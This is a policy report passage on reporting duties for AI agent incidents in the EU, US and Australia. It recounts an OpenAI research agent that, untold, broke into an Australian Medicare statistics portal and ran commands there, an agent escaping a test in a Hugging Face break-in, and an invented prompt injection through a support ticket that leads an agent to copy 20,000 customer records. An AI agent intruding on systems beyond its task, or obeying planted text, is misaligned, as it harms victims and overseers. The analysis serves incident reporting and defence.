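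In Australia, the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme covers government agencies and most businesses with a yearly turnover above A$3 million. They must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. Operators of critical infrastructure have 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly affects an essential service, and 72 hours for less serious ones.

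### Which harms lead to a report

| Harm | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity loss | Only through the financial thresholds in NIS2 and DORA | Only if a listed company considers the incident material | No general duty |
| Service disruption | NIS2 and DORA; the AI Act from 2027 if a high-risk system disrupts critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure act, once its rule applies; listed companies if material | Critical infrastructure rules |
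| Privacy breach | GDPR, and often NIS2 or DORA as well | State laws | Notifiable Data Breaches scheme |
| Cyber security incident | NIS2 and DORA; the AI Office for the most powerful models | Critical infrastructure act, once its rule applies; listed companies if material | Critical infrastructure rules |

Wasted work alone rarely passes a reporting threshold. The support company pays its 40 staff a total of $2,400 an hour. Treating a dollar as a euro, they would have to sit idle for about 42 hours to reach DORA's €100,000 threshold and 208 hours to reach NIS2's €500,000 threshold. Even these figures may overstate the reportable loss, because DORA's rules count overtime and extra staff but exclude the ordinary cost of running the business, and the company would have paid those wages anyway. Under DORA, an incident that passes the cost threshold is reportable only if it also passes another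 threshold or involved malicious access.

Losses from a stolen model key could pass a financial threshold much faster, since some thieves have run up charges of $100,000 in a day. But NIS2 mostly exempts small businesses, and the Mexican firm with the $82,314 bill would have been too small to be required to report such a loss in the EU.

### The support company's deadlines

Suppose the invented company is in the EU and discovers the takeover at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Someone has copied all 20,000 customer records, and customers can't get help for three hours after the company switches the agent off. The company's reporting duties depend on what kind of business it is.

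| If the company is | The 3-hour outage | The 20,000 records | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop selling its own household goods | No report | GDPR | Thursday, 9:00 |
| A cloud provider covered by NIS2 | A report only if the cloud service itself was down, or the disruption was severe | GDPR and probably NIS2 | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| A payment company | Counts towards DORA's thresholds if customers need the support desk to use a critical service | GDPR and probably DORA | Tuesday, 9:00, or earlier if the company classes the incident as major sooner |

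The shop might not have to report the outage to any regulator, even if it loses $15,000 in refunds and cancelled orders. But the theft of the records clearly puts customers at some risk, because the thief has names, contact details and invoices and may use them for convincing fraud. The company should therefore report the theft to the data protection authority by Thursday. It also has to tell the customers if the risk is high. The theft scores 4 under ENISA's formula, or 3 on a more generous reading, and both scores support telling them. The score is only an aid, though, and the company has to justify its decision under the GDPR.

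By Thursday the company may not know how many records the thief took. The GDPR allows organisations to supply information in stages, so the company can give the authority an upper limit of 20,000 and correct it later. It shouldn't wait for a final count. If its log later shows that the agent opened only 2,000 records, the overestimate will be easier to put right than a late report would have been.

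Financial losses could also make the incident significant under NIS2 for the cloud provider. If the incident's full cost of $309,400 counted as direct loss, it would exceed 5% of turnover only for a company with turnover below about $6.2 million. A larger company would still have to report a suspected malicious theft of data connected with its cloud service, whatever the cost.

Whether the ticket attack counts as "unauthorised access" under DORA would be a new question for most regulators, because the attacker never logged in and the agent opened the records with its own valid credentials. A regulator would probably still call the access unauthorised, since the attacker had no right to the data and obtained it through deception. A company would be unwise to skip a report on the grounds that the credentials were valid.

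### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without a public model's usual safeguards. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Nobody had told it to break in, so this was a control incident rather than misuse.

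The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) adds that the portal held non-sensitive information, although some of the files were not public. On the day of the announcement, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

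The break-in happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare payments. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

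OpenAI had the incident on record 54 days after the break-in and sent the email 29 days later, on day 83. A 72-hour rule that starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident would have covered only those last 29 days, and the email would have been 26 days late. Such a rule gives an organisation little reason to look for incidents sooner. Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security told Coker that if OpenAI couldn't see its own agent attacking someone else's system at the time, other companies should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

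Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The two judgements are compatible because the damage was small, as far as anyone knows, but the conduct was serious. OpenAI had let an agent operate on the internet without adequate control, then taken four weeks to write to the victim. Albanese ordered an urgent review and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He also complained about how slowly OpenAI disclosed the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

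Official systems also assess an incident's severity separately from the organisation's conduct. The Australian Signals Directorate grades incidents from category 6, the least severe, to category 1, based on the effect on the victim and the victim's importance. Under the GDPR, whether a breach must be reported depends on the risk to people. When an authority later sets a fine, it also considers whether the organisation was negligent, what it did to limit the damage and how the authority found out. A single score for severity and conduct would hide which companies need to change their behaviour, because the harm they suffer depends on luck as well as care.

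### Who has to report

The support company is both the agent's operator and the victim, so it is fairly clear who reports. In the Medicare case, OpenAI developed and ran the agent, but the victim was an Australian agency. The Australian duties described above fall mainly on whoever holds the data or runs the infrastructure, and none of them plainly required OpenAI to report.

Most reporting laws put the duty on the victim, who can say what was lost but may know nothing about the agent. The organisation that reported the breach in Spain recognised that an agent was responsible, but many victims would not. The operator usually has better records. Requiring operators to tell victims directly, as soon as they find that their agent has entered the victims' systems, would provide much of the missing information, though criminal operators would not comply.

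If the support company had bought its agent from a vendor that handled customer data on its behalf, the GDPR would require the vendor to tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company would still have to tell the authority. Under the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system will have to tell the provider about a serious incident. A company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and user, so it would have no separate provider to tell.

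Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of "many hands". The model's developer, the agent's builder and the business using it each know part of what happened, and the act depends on them sharing that information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers think a research exemption puts the kind of test involved in the break-in outside the act. If they are right, the duty to report could depend on whether an agent escaped from a test or from a product, even though the harm to the victim would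 be the same. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### A record that others can use

Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the purposes of incident reports include early warning, accountability and timely correction (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*). The EU also wants its reporting to fit with international efforts such as the OECD's incident monitor (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A report containing only "AI agent involved, 20,000 records exposed" would meet few of these aims, because another company couldn't tell from it whether its own agent had the same weakness.

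A useful record of the support company's takeover would include the following.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who directed the agent? | An outsider, through text in a ticket |
| What could it do, and what did it do? | It could read 20,000 records and email anyone; it copied all 20,000 |
| Which model, tools and safeguards was it using? | Exact versions, with no limit on records per ticket |
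| When did each stage happen? | Times of entry, discovery, switch-off and report |
| What was the harm? | Records, hours of outage and working time, each counted separately |
| How sure is the company? | The database log is complete; the agent's own log has gaps |
| What would have stopped it? | Releasing only the record of the customer who sent the ticket |
| How much work does the agent do? | 400 tickets a day |

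The answer about certainty matters because "no evidence of access" can mean that investigators checked a complete log or that there was no log to check. The last answer lets researchers compare the number of incidents with the amount of work agents do, which they can't currently do with public collections. The record also needs a reference number shared by the operator, the developer and the victim, or their three reports could appear in a database as three incidents.

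Some incident details, such as the exact wording of a planted message, should stay confidential until developers have a defence, because they would help other attackers. But a description of how the message reached the agent would help defenders straight away.

Investigators also need to see the agent as it was at the time of the incident. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule doesn't cover the support company's agent, but the company should still save a copy of the agent's memory before removing the false note. Removing the note makes the agent safer to restart, but it also destroys evidence of how the attack worked.
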